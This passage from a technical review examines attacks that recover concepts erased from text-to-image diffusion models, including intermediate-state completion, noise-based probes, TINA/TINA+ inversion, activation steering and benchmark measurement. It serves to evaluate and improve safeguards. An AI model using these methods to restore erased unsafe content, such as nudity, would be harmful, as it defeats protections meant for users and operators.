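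A negative control would settle the matter. It would be a model trained on data without the concept and given the same half-finished states. If it finished about as many churches as the UCE model, the test would be measuring what the state already contains. If it finished very few, the UCE model must be using something that erasure did not remove. Training such a control at full scale would take a lot of compute. The filtered training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, as Gandikota and colleagues note, and the filter still let explicit content through. A small model and a fully labelled dataset would be more practical, and the labels would make it possible to check that the concept is absent from the data.

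A simpler comparison needs no training. The unedited model could resume from its own states at step 10 and finish denoising them with null text, which would isolate the effect of losing the text guidance. A rate near 62 per cent would mean that UCE had, in effect, only switched off the guidance for one word. A rate well above that would mean that the edit had also damaged the denoiser's handling of the object, so UCE would deserve some credit for the removal.

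My reading of the numbers without these controls would be circular, so the ranking is safer than the absolute rates.

 All seven edited models took over states from the same original model, so whatever the state contributes, it contributes to each of them.

### The noise-based probe

Lu and colleagues also looked for traces of the concept without using the original model. Their noise-based probe leaves the prompt and weights unchanged but adds more random noise than usual at each step, so the trajectory reaches states that a deterministic sampler would miss. For each prompt, they tried 24 combinations of settings and used CLIP to select the image that best matched the concept.

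| Sampling | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, as above | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Standard DDPM sampler | 16.9% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| Noise-based probe, best of 24 | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% |

Picking the best of 24 images raises the rate even if the extra noise does nothing. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, as with ESD-u under the plain prompt, at least one of 24 would succeed in 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21 per cent, of cases. With UCE's 4.4 per cent, at least one would succeed in 66 per cent of cases, three times what the probe achieved. The true effect of selection is smaller, because attempts on the same prompt are not independent (some objects come back more easily than others) and CLIP may not select the one image that the classifier would have recognised. How much smaller cannot be determined from these results. Generating 24 ordinary images per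 prompt, with new seeds and the same selection by CLIP, would separate the effect of the noise from that of the extra attempts.

The middle row is arguably better evidence because only the probe used a search over 24 settings. An ordinary DDPM sampler already produced the erased object 4 to 13 times as often as the plain-prompt test. Attributing this to the sampler's noise would require repeating both tests with the same prompts and starting noises.

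Lu and colleagues support the probe with a proof sketch arguing that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. The sketch assumes that the edited model has kept a weak signal of the concept, which is the point in dispute. A positive probability is also weak evidence, because Gaussian noise can in principle reach any state in any model.

Another probe used the gradient of a small classifier, trained on noisy latents, to push each state towards the concept. It recovered traces of the concept even from models that had resisted the other probes. But the classifier has learned what the object looks like and might supply features that the denoiser lacks. The same negative control would help here, because if the classifier can also produce churches from a model never trained on them, the probe can't be used to tell whether erasure removed the concept.

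### The cost of stronger erasure

The methods that do best in the completion test also damage other concepts the most. For each erased concept, Lu and colleagues used the other twelve as controls and measured how often the classifier recognised them.

| Method | Erased object, original model runs 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 54.8% | 71.3% |
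| ESD-u | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The unedited model scores 78.0 per cent on the same set of objects. Against this rough baseline, UCE loses about 3 points, and STEREO and gradient ascent each lose about 25. Task vectors do better than STEREO in both columns, but STEREO is more robust to UnlearnDiffAtk.

General damage could explain some of the low completion rates, since a model that draws everything badly will also draw churches badly, but it can't explain all of them. After gradient ascent, the model successfully draws unrelated concepts about two thirds as often as the baseline, but it finishes the erased object only 4 per cent as often. The two columns measure different tasks, though, because the unrelated pictures start from fresh noise and the erased objects start half-drawn. A fairer check would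 have each edited model finish half-drawn pictures of objects it is supposed to keep. If the gradient-ascent model can finish a golf ball but not a church, the loss is specific to the church.

Milder methods have side effects too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested six methods, including UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, with 20,224 images per model. Every method affected concepts close in meaning to the erased one and failed to erase compositional concepts, which combine several simpler ones. How much of this counts as damage depends on what the operator wanted. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and there is no agreed answer.

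Better-chosen targets can reduce the side effects. Bui and colleagues select a target for each unwanted concept instead of mapping them all to null text, and report that this preserves unrelated concepts better while still erasing the unwanted one. *SuMa* maps a concept onto a close neighbour, so that a prompt for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. A close target gives the prompt a definite concept to steer towards, which might also help the model resist an intermediate state supplied early in the trajectory. But choosing a different target does not by itself lower the erased concept's unconditional likelihood. A completion test on these models would show how much of the concept remains.

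## What does regeneration without any text prove about an erased model?

An erased model can redraw a picture of the erased concept on null text if someone first works out a suitable starting noise from that picture. Xiang and colleagues showed this in March 2026 with a method they call TINA, short for text-free inversion attack, and described the result as "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge survives erasure. Their argument runs as follows:

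1. There is a starting noise from which the erased model, given null text, reproduces an image of the concept.
2. Only a model that has learned the concept could do this.
3. So the erased model still contains what it learned about the concept.

Their experiments leave little doubt that such noises exist. The weak point is the claim that only a model that has learned the concept could use them. In August the same group published a revised method, TINA+, and a test in which an untrained network also reproduced the pictures.

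### How the search works

To start the search, Xiang and colleagues generate a picture of the concept with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. They encode it as a latent and invert the latent with the erased model, using null text. To avoid the errors that build up in standard DDIM inversion, TINA adjusts each state to satisfy the exact inversion formula from the opening section as closely as possible. The erased model then generates an image from the resulting noise, again using null text, and a classifier decides whether the image shows the concept.

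Classifier-free guidance has no effect when regeneration uses no text. Xiang and colleagues left the guidance scale at 7.5, but the conditional and unconditional predictions both use null text, so their difference is zero at every step. An edit that only weakens the effect of the concept's name therefore can't interfere with regeneration. The erased model also runs every step, whereas in Lu and colleagues' completion test the unedited model ran the first few.

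### Results on erased models

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ with 50 pictures per concept. The table compares TINA+ with the most successful text-based attack on the same edited model. It covers models edited with ESD and with STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts. A tench is a freshwater fish.

| Erased concept | ESD, best text-based attack | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, best text-based attack | STEREO, TINA+ |
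|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 66% | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 32% | 74% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 58% | 84% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench | 46% | 64% | 2% | 66% |
| Van Gogh's style | 32% | 60% | 4% | 46% |

Text-based attacks on STEREO reach 0 to 2 per cent for the tench and 0 to 4 per cent for Van Gogh's style. Judged by these attacks alone, STEREO would seem to have erased both concepts.

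The effect also occurs in PixArt, which uses a transformer denoiser instead of a U-Net. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from the model, prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 cases.

TINA+ doesn't always beat the text-based attacks. Against Forget-Me-Not, an older erasure method, an adversarial prompt search recovered the tench in every case and TINA+ in 82 per cent. The TINA+ rate depends little on the erasure method, ranging across eight methods from 64 to 82 per cent for the tench and from 78 to 94 per cent for churches. Perhaps all eight leave the concept largely intact, or perhaps the score mostly measures how well the search can reconstruct a picture, which would also make it similar for every model.

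AdvUnlearn is a rough reference point, because its recommended version leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. If Xiang and colleagues tested that version, its rates (80 per cent for the tench, 92 for churches and 68 for Van Gogh) are close to what an unedited denoiser would score. STEREO's rates are 14, 14 and 22 points lower, but STEREO also makes the model worse at drawing unrelated things, which may account for some of the reduction.

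The comparison with text-based attacks is also uneven, because TINA+ starts from the picture it has to reproduce. Textual inversion, the closest text-based rival, learns from example pictures but then has to produce new ones. In the March study, Xiang and colleagues trained it on 6 Van Gogh pictures or 30 tench pictures and scored it on 50 new images. Its score of 2 per cent for generating new tenches therefore can't be compared directly with TINA+'s 66 per cent for reproducing given ones.

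The score also depends on the quality of the search. For the tench under ESD, TINA reached 70 per cent in the March study but only 46 per cent when it had too few rounds of adjustment, although the edited model was the same in both tests. A low score may therefore result from a poor search even when the model has kept the concept.

### An untrained network can reproduce the pictures too

In August, Xiang and colleagues ran a negative control on a U-Net with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about images, so every success is a false positive. They used 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of a celebrity's face. One variant in the table, explained below, changes only where the search begins.

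| Search, run on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style | Celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with the new starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA scored 60 per cent on a network with no knowledge at all, which undermines the March result. In that study, TINA scored 44 per cent for Van Gogh's style under STEREO, and Xiang and colleagues argued that even this showed a substantial part of the knowledge persisted.

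The exact inversion formula explains how this can happen, because it is the DDIM sampling step rearranged. If the search satisfies the formula at every step, running DDIM forwards from z_T leads back to the original latent, whatever the weights are. In practice the reconstruction isn't exact, because Xiang and colleagues regenerate the image with a slightly different sampler and the search is never perfect. With very small steps, any smooth network can be run in both directions, so every picture has a starting noise, and the existence of that noise is weak evidence of anything.

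In the extreme case, a network that always predicts zero noise reproduces every picture perfectly even though it can't draw anything. Going from ᾱ_s = 0.64 to ᾱ_t = 0.36, inversion multiplies each entry by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so 1.1 becomes 0.825. Sampling divides by 0.75 and returns 1.1. After all the inversion steps, the "starting noise" is just a very faint copy of the picture, which the sampler scales back to full brightness.

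A real untrained network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed the same symptom. Along its trajectories, the sum of a state's squared entries fell far below the sum for a properly noised picture.

### The correction and what it checks

TINA+ makes two changes. It skips the least noisy part of the inversion and starts from a copy of the latent mixed with ordinary Gaussian noise. For the remaining steps, it penalises states whose norm is too small.

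The expected length follows from the mixing formula. If D is the number of entries in the latent, the squared length of z_t, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy, has the mean

m_t = ᾱ_t · |z_0|² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

and the variance

v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)² · D + 4ᾱ_t (1 − ᾱ_t) · |z_0|²

The score r_t = (|z_t|² − m_t) / √v_t measures how many standard deviations |z_t|² is from m_t. TINA+ adds a penalty when r_t falls below −10, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance below −10.

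A Stable Diffusion 1.4 latent for a 512 × 512-pixel picture has D = 16,384. With an invented value of |z_0|² = 12,000 and ᾱ_t = 0.36, the expected energy is 0.36 × 12,000 + 0.64 × 16,384, or about 14,806, and the standard deviation is about 156. The network that always predicts zero arrives at 0.6 times the picture, which has an energy of 4,320. Its score is −67, which is 57 standard deviations past the tolerance, so the penalty is about 3,250. An energy above roughly 13,240 would incur no penalty.

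The test is deliberately lenient, and Xiang and colleagues call it a weak criterion. It reduces 16,384 numbers to a single sum and ignores how they are arranged. In the example, multiplying the clean picture by 1.11 gives an energy of about 14,806 and a score of 0, so a state with no noise in it passes perfectly. A faint copy of the picture hidden under a convincing-looking pattern could pass too. The test also sets no upper limit on the energy, and it tolerates a shortfall of up to 10 standard deviations, which a state made by adding Gaussian noise would almost never reach.

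Still, the correction removed the false positives that prompted it and hardly changed the results on edited models. For Van Gogh's style, the average over eight erasure methods was 69.5 per cent with TINA and 66.8 per cent with TINA+. For the tench, the average over the five methods that both studies tested was 72 per cent with both TINA and TINA+. If the edited models had relied on the same collapse in length as the untrained network, their rates should have dropped too. The small change in their rates is the best evidence in the two studies, and it makes the comparison between edited and untrained models convincing for Van Gogh's style.

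This result is weaker evidence about objects, because the control included no object class. False-positive rates can differ a lot between targets (60 and 88 per cent for TINA), so a rate of zero for Van Gogh and one face doesn't guarantee zero for fish or churches.

The larger problem is that the network used for comparison, an untrained U-Net, has learned nothing about edges, textures, lighting, people or other fish, as well as nothing about the erased concept. An erased model retains this general knowledge, so it may be able to rebuild a picture of a tench from what it has learned about scales, water and hands holding things up for the camera, even if nothing specific to tenches is left. Ruling this out would require a model trained without images of the concept, a control that the completion test also lacks.

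The failures in the March study suggest that specific knowledge does matter, at least for style. Under STEREO, the unsuccessful Van Gogh reconstructions kept the layout of the original but lost its brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO disturbs the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style is spread more thinly over the weights than an object. If the starting noise had supplied everything, the brushwork should have come back with the layout. But because the noise could have supplied the layout, a recognisable layout is no evidence of knowledge, and an object classifier may need little more than the layout to identify the object.

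### What would separate knowledge from reconstruction

The most direct test would use pictures of things absent from the model's training data, such as a product launched after the data were collected. If TINA+ reproduced these as often as it did the erased tench, its success with the tench would not be evidence about erasure. Neither study included this test. The unedited model generated all the target pictures, which makes them favourable cases because the edited model still has most of the same weights.

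Xiang and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. In March they switched from tenches to parachutes for PixArt because it couldn't generate a tench. They could still have run the search on tench pictures as an easy control on a trained network. The control would have been imperfect, because PixArt's training images may have included tenches even though it couldn't generate one from the name.

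Another possible test is to change the starting noise slightly. With ᾱ_T = 0.01, a network that always predicts zero divides the starting noise by 0.1, so a change of 0.1 in each entry grows to 1 in the finished latent, which would ruin the picture. A denoiser that has learned the concept should remove much of the change or turn it into different detail, such as another fish in a similar pose. If the tench dissolved or became a carp, the original noise would seem to encode one particular picture. Liu and colleagues used the idea of connected regions when they searched for noises that make ordinary prompts fail, but Xiang and colleagues don't report testing small changes to their noises.

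Xiang and colleagues computed 50 starting noises each for tenches, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, then plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items tend to lie together. The noises formed no clear groups, but the activations they caused at the U-Net's bottleneck formed one group per concept. In March, Xiang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the knowledge persists, and in August only as consistent with it. According to the August description, they fed the noises for each concept into the model from which ESD had erased that concept. The four groups therefore came from four differently edited networks and might reflect the edits rather than the pictures. Feeding all 200 noises into each of the four models would distinguish these explanations.

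The most useful test is whether the model can generate new instances of the erased concept. Someone who already has a picture of a tench gains little from a model that can only reproduce it, so TINA+ is more interesting as a probe than as an attack. If the concept remains in a usable form, some fixed intervention should make the model generate images of tenches that nobody supplied.

### An audit with sparse autoencoders

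Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested this with activation steering. Their method, SAE-Audit, needs access to both the original and the edited model. It starts with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the original model's activations, splits the activations of both models into the same list of features. The audit picks a few dozen features that respond to the cat in the original model but much less after erasure. It combines their original strengths into one direction and adds it to the edited model's activations during generation.

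Shi and colleagues use the same direction for all prompts and seeds, and they tested it on scenes they had not used to construct it. They add it with equal strength at every position in the picture, so it can't specify where a cat's ears or legs belong. Any correct anatomy must come from the edited model. This is a considerable advantage over TINA+, which derives the starting noise from a complete picture.

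However, the audit still uses text. Its prompts name the concept, and it adds the direction only to the prompted run of the denoiser, where CFG amplifies the direction's effect.

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE but not STEREO, on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough cases in which the erasure had initially worked. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features did significantly better than random features, by at least 20 percentage points. 40 of the 67 combinations met this standard under at least one of two rules for choosing the layers, including 21 of the 23 object combinations but only 5 of the 19 style combinations.

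The next table gives average detection rates under the more successful rule.

| What was added to the edited model | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Random features of matching strength | 4% | 1% |
| Another concept's features | 4% | 9% |
| The concept's own weakened features | 68% | 24% |
| Plain difference between average activations | 20% | 37% |
| For comparison: the unedited model | 100% | 71% |

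For objects, the audit broadly agrees with TINA+. Pushing the model in the right direction often brings the object back in new scenes, while pushing it hard in an arbitrary direction does almost nothing. The results for ESD also fit those of Lu and colleagues, who found that ESD-u resisted completion better than ESD-x. In the audit, the rate for cats was 74 per cent after ESD-x and 10 per cent after ESD-u. But bicycles reached 100 per cent after both, so even ESD-u, the more thorough edit, doesn't keep every object erased.

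An image can count as a detection without properly showing the object. Some images contained cat fur but no cat. The bicycle scenes were supposed to include a person, and a detector found a person in 99 to 100 per cent of the original and erased images. Under the more successful rule, it found a person in only 1 per cent of the steered images, because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture. One would expect this repetition from adding the same direction everywhere, and it means the 100 per cent detection rate for bicycles partly measures texture.

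Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their main results are also exploratory. Results on the test scenes influenced some design choices, and the count of 40 uses the better of two rules for each combination. When they fixed the direction for cats under UCE in advance and generated new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15 per cent), down from 76 per cent earlier, and in none of 48 with random features. Three raters judged another sample for cats under UCE and accepted both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 steered images, against 1 of 20 with random features. The effect is real in this case, but much smaller than the main results suggest. A small trial on a FLUX model, with one dog breed and one erasure method, gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, which is too close to support a conclusion.

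### Styles and the limits of a negative result

For Van Gogh's style, the two approaches appear to disagree. The audit's chosen features reached 12 per cent after ESD-x, 15 per cent after UCE and 0 per cent after ESD-u, and none of these results met the standard for recovery. Shi and colleagues also ran TINA, without the later correction, on some of the same models, and it scored 75 per cent for Van Gogh under ESD-x and 100 per cent for cats under UCE. Supplying the exact picture makes a large difference for the style, but the untrained network scored 60 per cent, so the 75 per cent alone doesn't show that the erased model kept the style.

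But the low score for sparse features doesn't show that the style is gone either. The plain difference between average activations reached 65 per cent for Van Gogh under UCE, although the images had his brushwork but not the requested composition. A few dozen features may not be enough to capture a style. All five successes for styles were for Georges Seurat, and a closer check of two of them showed that the detector did not reliably distinguish Seurat from pointillism in general.

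Results for textual inversion show most clearly why negative results need caution. Xiang and colleagues report that it recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model in only 8 per cent of cases, and present this as evidence that image inversion can recover what text can't. Shi and colleagues report 100 per cent on ESD-x, but they trained the new word for longer, used 25 pictures instead of 6, and used a different style detector. The gap could therefore have several causes, but it is large enough to cast doubt, at least for ESD, on the claim that text could no longer recover the style.

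Shi and colleagues are more cautious about what survives erasure than Xiang and colleagues were in March. Their direction comes from the original model, so the edited model may be using information that the audit put back, and they say that how much it retained "remains unresolved". The direction can even produce the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. A direction without any layout can't supply a whole cat, but it could supply enough for a model that is good at generating four-legged animals to generate one. As with TINA+, a test would be to add the same direction to a comparable model trained without cats. The two models' activations would have to correspond, so it would be easiest to start both from the same partly trained checkpoint, after checking that its training data contained no cats, and then include cat pictures in the remaining data for only one of them.

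## How should robustness to steering of intermediate states be measured?

Most claims about attacks on intermediate states rest on the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these rates often fails to show which system is safer or which attack works better, because researchers compare unlike quantities or measure something other than what they intend. Its running example is jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety rules), but the objection applies equally to image models. An ASR depends on the safeguard, but also on the targets, the number of tries, the detector and the unmodified model's abilities.

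### Targets and baselines

Much of the evidence on erased objects comes from *Imagenette*, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, including churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tenches. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) argues that tasks this simple fail to measure true erasure performance.

Researchers also select targets by outcome. Shi and colleagues tested only cases in which the original model drew the target and the erased model did not. They excluded about a fifth of the candidates because the erased model drew the target without steering. This selection sets the erased models' baseline rate of drawing the target at or near 0 per cent, which isolates the effect of steering but leaves out failures that need no attack. Readers need to know how often the erased model draws the target both with and without steering.

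The unmodified model's rate matters just as much. *UnHype* (2026) used 95 prompts aimed at nudity. Without an attack, a detector flagged 74.7 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.2 per cent of those from a model edited with ESD. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates were 90.3 and 43.2 per cent, so the attack worked a little under half as often on the edited model as on the unmodified one.

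A model that never learned the concept would set the lower end of the scale. If that model scored 10 per cent (an invented figure), the edited model would have kept (43.2 − 10) / (90.3 − 10), or 41 per cent, of the difference in score that comes from learning the concept. In tests that start from a picture of the target, the lower end can be far above zero, as the untrained network's score shows.

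### Tries

Researchers can measure the share of images that show the target or the share of prompts that produce it at least once. If each image has an independent 10 per cent chance of showing the target, then with 20 seeds per prompt, about 10 per cent of images would be expected to show it, but about 88 per cent of prompts would be expected to produce it at least once. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In tests by Xue and colleagues on FLUX.1 Dev, SAeUron lowered the share of flagged images but raised the share of prompts with at least one flagged image among ten.

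Shi and colleagues also ran the noise-based probe of Lu and colleagues, but with only one image per case, and recovered 9 per cent of erased objects and no erased styles. Lu and colleagues had taken the best of 24 images per case, and recovered the object in 22 to 31 per cent of cases for UCE and the two versions of ESD. The two studies used different concepts and detectors, so the number of images may explain only part of the gap.

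### How uncertain is 46 per cent?

TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from a STEREO model in 23 of 50 cases, or 46 per cent. The Wilson formula gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for a success rate p measured on n independent images:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.46 and n = 50, the interval runs from 33 to 60 per cent, so a rival method with 30 successes in 50 would not be clearly better. Even 0 successes in 50 are consistent with a true rate of up to 7 per cent.

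Quadrupling the number of images halves the width of the confidence interval. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which trains erasure methods on more varied starting noises, also reports a 46 per cent failure rate for ordinary ESD. It counted 92 failures in 200 attacks with one seed each, which gives an interval of 39 to 53 per cent. The new training lowered the count to 80, with an interval of 33 to 47 per cent, so the improvement could be due to chance. For another method, EAP, the count fell from 107 to 76, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more precise, since both versions were tested with the same attacks.

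Low rates should be reported with the number of images behind them. In a test with ten erased celebrities, *TEA* (2026) reports rates of 4.0 per cent under one attack (two of 50 images) and 0.8 per cent under another (two of 250).

### Detector errors

Two studies can use the same detector but apply different criteria for a detection. For objects, *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) requires the target to be the classifier's top prediction, while *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) accepts it anywhere in the top three. For nudity, both use NudeNet, but the first flags an image above a confidence of 0.45 and the second above 0.75.

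If a detector finds a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true rate q follows from the measured rate m:

q = (m − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 90 per cent of successful attacks (s = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failed ones (f = 0.05), a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 46 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 48 per cent, because the missed successes and false positives nearly cancel. A measured 6 per cent corresponds to a true rate of only 1.2 per cent. False positives therefore matter most for the strongest safeguards, where detector errors may account for all of a small difference in ASR.

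The correction assumes that s and f stay the same under attack. Steered images often contain fragments and textures that were absent from the detector's training photographs, so researchers should estimate both rates by having people label a sample of the attacked images. When Liu and colleagues did this for their failure-inducing noises, annotators confirmed only 81 per cent of the successes that the classifiers had counted on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

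### M-ErasureBench

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the same erased models with prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. They erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, separately with ESD, UCE and Receler, which uses adversarial training. Every test used the DDIM sampler with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They used GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in text, to check whether the erased class was visible.

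For each class, the unmodified model generated 150 reference pictures. In the embedding tests, the attacker learns an embedding for a new word from a reference picture and puts that word in the prompt. In the latent tests, the attacker inverts the picture into noise and generates a new image from it with one of four texts. The white-box attacker computes the embedding or noise on the erased model itself, while the black-box attacker computes it on the unmodified model and transfers the result. The table shows the share of images in which the detector found the erased class.

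| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts (unmodified model: 96.1%) | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts (unmodified model: 95.0%) | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding, black-box, noise added to the reference picture | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent, white-box, null text | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
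| Latent, white-box, "image" | 70.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Latent, white-box, "object" | 55.7% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Latent, white-box, name of the class | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Latent, black-box, null text | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent, black-box, "image" | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
| Latent, black-box, "object" | 53.1% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Latent, black-box, name of the class | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

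ESD does worst on plain prompts but best on black-box latents with null text, where it has the lowest rate in all ten classes. Receler does best on every prompt and embedding test but not on most latent tests. Someone who ranked the methods by prompts alone would choose Receler and might wrongly expect it to withstand altered starting noise.

UCE's null-text rates are almost the same whether the noise comes from the erased model or the unmodified one, even class by class. UCE edits how the model responds to particular words, so on null text it probably behaves much like the original. Weng and colleagues report no results for the unmodified model on embeddings or latents, so UCE's 95 per cent can serve as a rough substitute for that baseline.

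The white-box null-text row is weak evidence that the concepts survive, because even an untrained network can reproduce many pictures that way. The black-box row avoids this problem, but ESD's 57 per cent is ambiguous. The edit could have damaged the model's handling of ships, or changed the denoiser so much that noises from the original model no longer fit. Inverting pictures of classes that the edit was supposed to keep would distinguish these explanations, but the study includes neither this control nor any measure of the edited models' general image quality.

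Another test used noises from Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4. With null text, the rates were 89.9 per cent for ESD, 78.1 for UCE and 90.5 for Receler. Weng and colleagues describe these as consistently higher than with noises from version 1.4, but UCE's rate is 17 points lower. UCE moves from worst to best when the attacker switches to a closely related source model.

Rates also differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. UCE's rate on plain prompts ranges from 3.3 per cent for birds to 44.0 per cent for automobiles. Treating its 1,500 images as independent gives an interval of 16.6 to 20.5 per cent around the average. Treating the ten classes as a sample from all the objects someone might erase gives roughly 8 to 29 per cent, which is the relevant interval for an untested concept.

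### EMMA and other benchmarks

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covers far more concepts but alters no intermediate states. The benchmark has 13 measures and 206 concepts, including 79 objects and 40 artistic styles. Some prompts name the erased concept, and others describe it without the name, for example a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The table gives recognition rates for three of the five erasure methods, including MACE, which edits cross-attention. *EMMA* reports the first two columns as the percentage *not* recognised, so the table shows 100 minus those figures.

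| Domain and model | Erased concept, named | Erased concept, long description | Unrelated concepts | Similar concepts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, unmodified | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.9 |
| Objects, ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.8 |
| Objects, UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 |
| Objects, MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |
| Styles, unmodified | 67.8% | 10.9% | 67.5% | 68.7% | 111.1 |
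| Styles, ESD | 1.7% | 4.5% | 31.3% | 20.0% | 86.4 |
| Styles, UCE | 4.7% | 6.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% | 99.2 |
| Styles, MACE | 3.6% | 6.9% | 62.4% | 58.1% | 91.9 |

For objects, MACE ranks first when the prompt names the concept and UCE ranks first with long descriptions, so rankings change even when every test uses text. For styles, long descriptions reveal little about erasure, because the unmodified model produces a recognisable style from them in only 10.9 per cent of images, so a model that had erased nothing would score 89 per cent on erasure.

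According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), evaluations increasingly check neighbouring concepts, paraphrases, combinations of concepts and changes of style or context. These checks are useful, but none requires altering an intermediate state. Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit comes closer to a combined test because it first checks ordinary prompts and then steers the same model's activations. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists two attacks that work through the starting noise. Memories of Forgotten Concepts finds this noise by inversion, and IVO also tries to keep the image consistent with the prompt. A fuller benchmark would combine EMMA's range of concepts and its checks on similar concepts with M-ErasureBench's access levels.

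### When a worse model looks more robust

A model that draws only noise has an ASR of zero, so every result needs a measure of what the safeguard costs. FID compares generated and reference images through the features that a standard image classifier, Inception, computes for them. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

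FID is calculated without the prompt. In EMMA's style tests, ESD improves the FID from 111.1 to 86.4 while recognition of unrelated styles falls from 67.5 to 31.3 per cent. The reference images are everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, so a model that produces ordinary photographs instead of paintings presumably gets closer to them. The better FID here coincides with severe damage to unrelated styles, although Wei and colleagues conclude that most methods preserve image quality. FID also tends to be higher for small samples, so the sample sizes have to match.

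The CLIP score compares an image with its prompt by taking the cosine similarity between CLIP's numerical representations of the two. Some studies multiply it by 100, so scores of 0.31 and 31 are equivalent. The score can miss fine differences, and a drop does not always indicate damage. *ActErase* (2026) points out that COCO captions may include things associated with the erased concept, so a successful edit should change some of those images.

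The most informative check is to test named concepts directly, especially those similar to the erased one. Erasing one object with ESD lowers scores by 7 points on unrelated objects and 20 on similar ones. Even these figures could understate the damage to a safeguard's robustness score, because general damage lowers the results for both groups. Most studies lack a comparison with the edited model's rate on the concepts it should keep, measured under the same state attack.

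*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) combines robustness and image quality into one score, BEUS, by rescaling ASR and FID and taking their harmonic mean. If a safeguard scored 0.95 on robustness and 0.10 on quality, the ordinary mean would be 0.53 and the harmonic mean 0.18. The harmonic mean therefore penalises a ruined model heavily, but only if the quality measure detects the damage. In EMMA's style results, FID would have given the damaged model a better score.

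### When the attack and the score use the same model

Researchers often use CLIP to guide an attack, select its best image and score the result. An optimiser can then find images that CLIP rates highly but people do not recognise. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used CLIP both to select images in their noise-based probe and to measure artistic styles. Scoring with a separate detector reduces the problem, but detectors trained on similar data can share weaknesses, so a human check is still useful.

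*Erased but Exploitable* (2026) follows this advice only in part. It judges nudity with a detector that its search never used, and its attack has a success rate of 86 to 99 per cent in most tests. A stricter rule also requires the image to match the prompt and look good. Under that rule, the success rate of the older Ring-A-Bell attack drops to zero on every erased model. But the comparison favours the new attack, which optimised those same two scores while Ring-A-Bell did not.

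The CLIP score also depends on which images are included. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* averages it only over successful attacks, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries could still score well. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) treats a lower CLIP score on unsafe prompts as a sign of successful erasure, but the score would also fall if the model had simply become worse.

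### What a study needs to report

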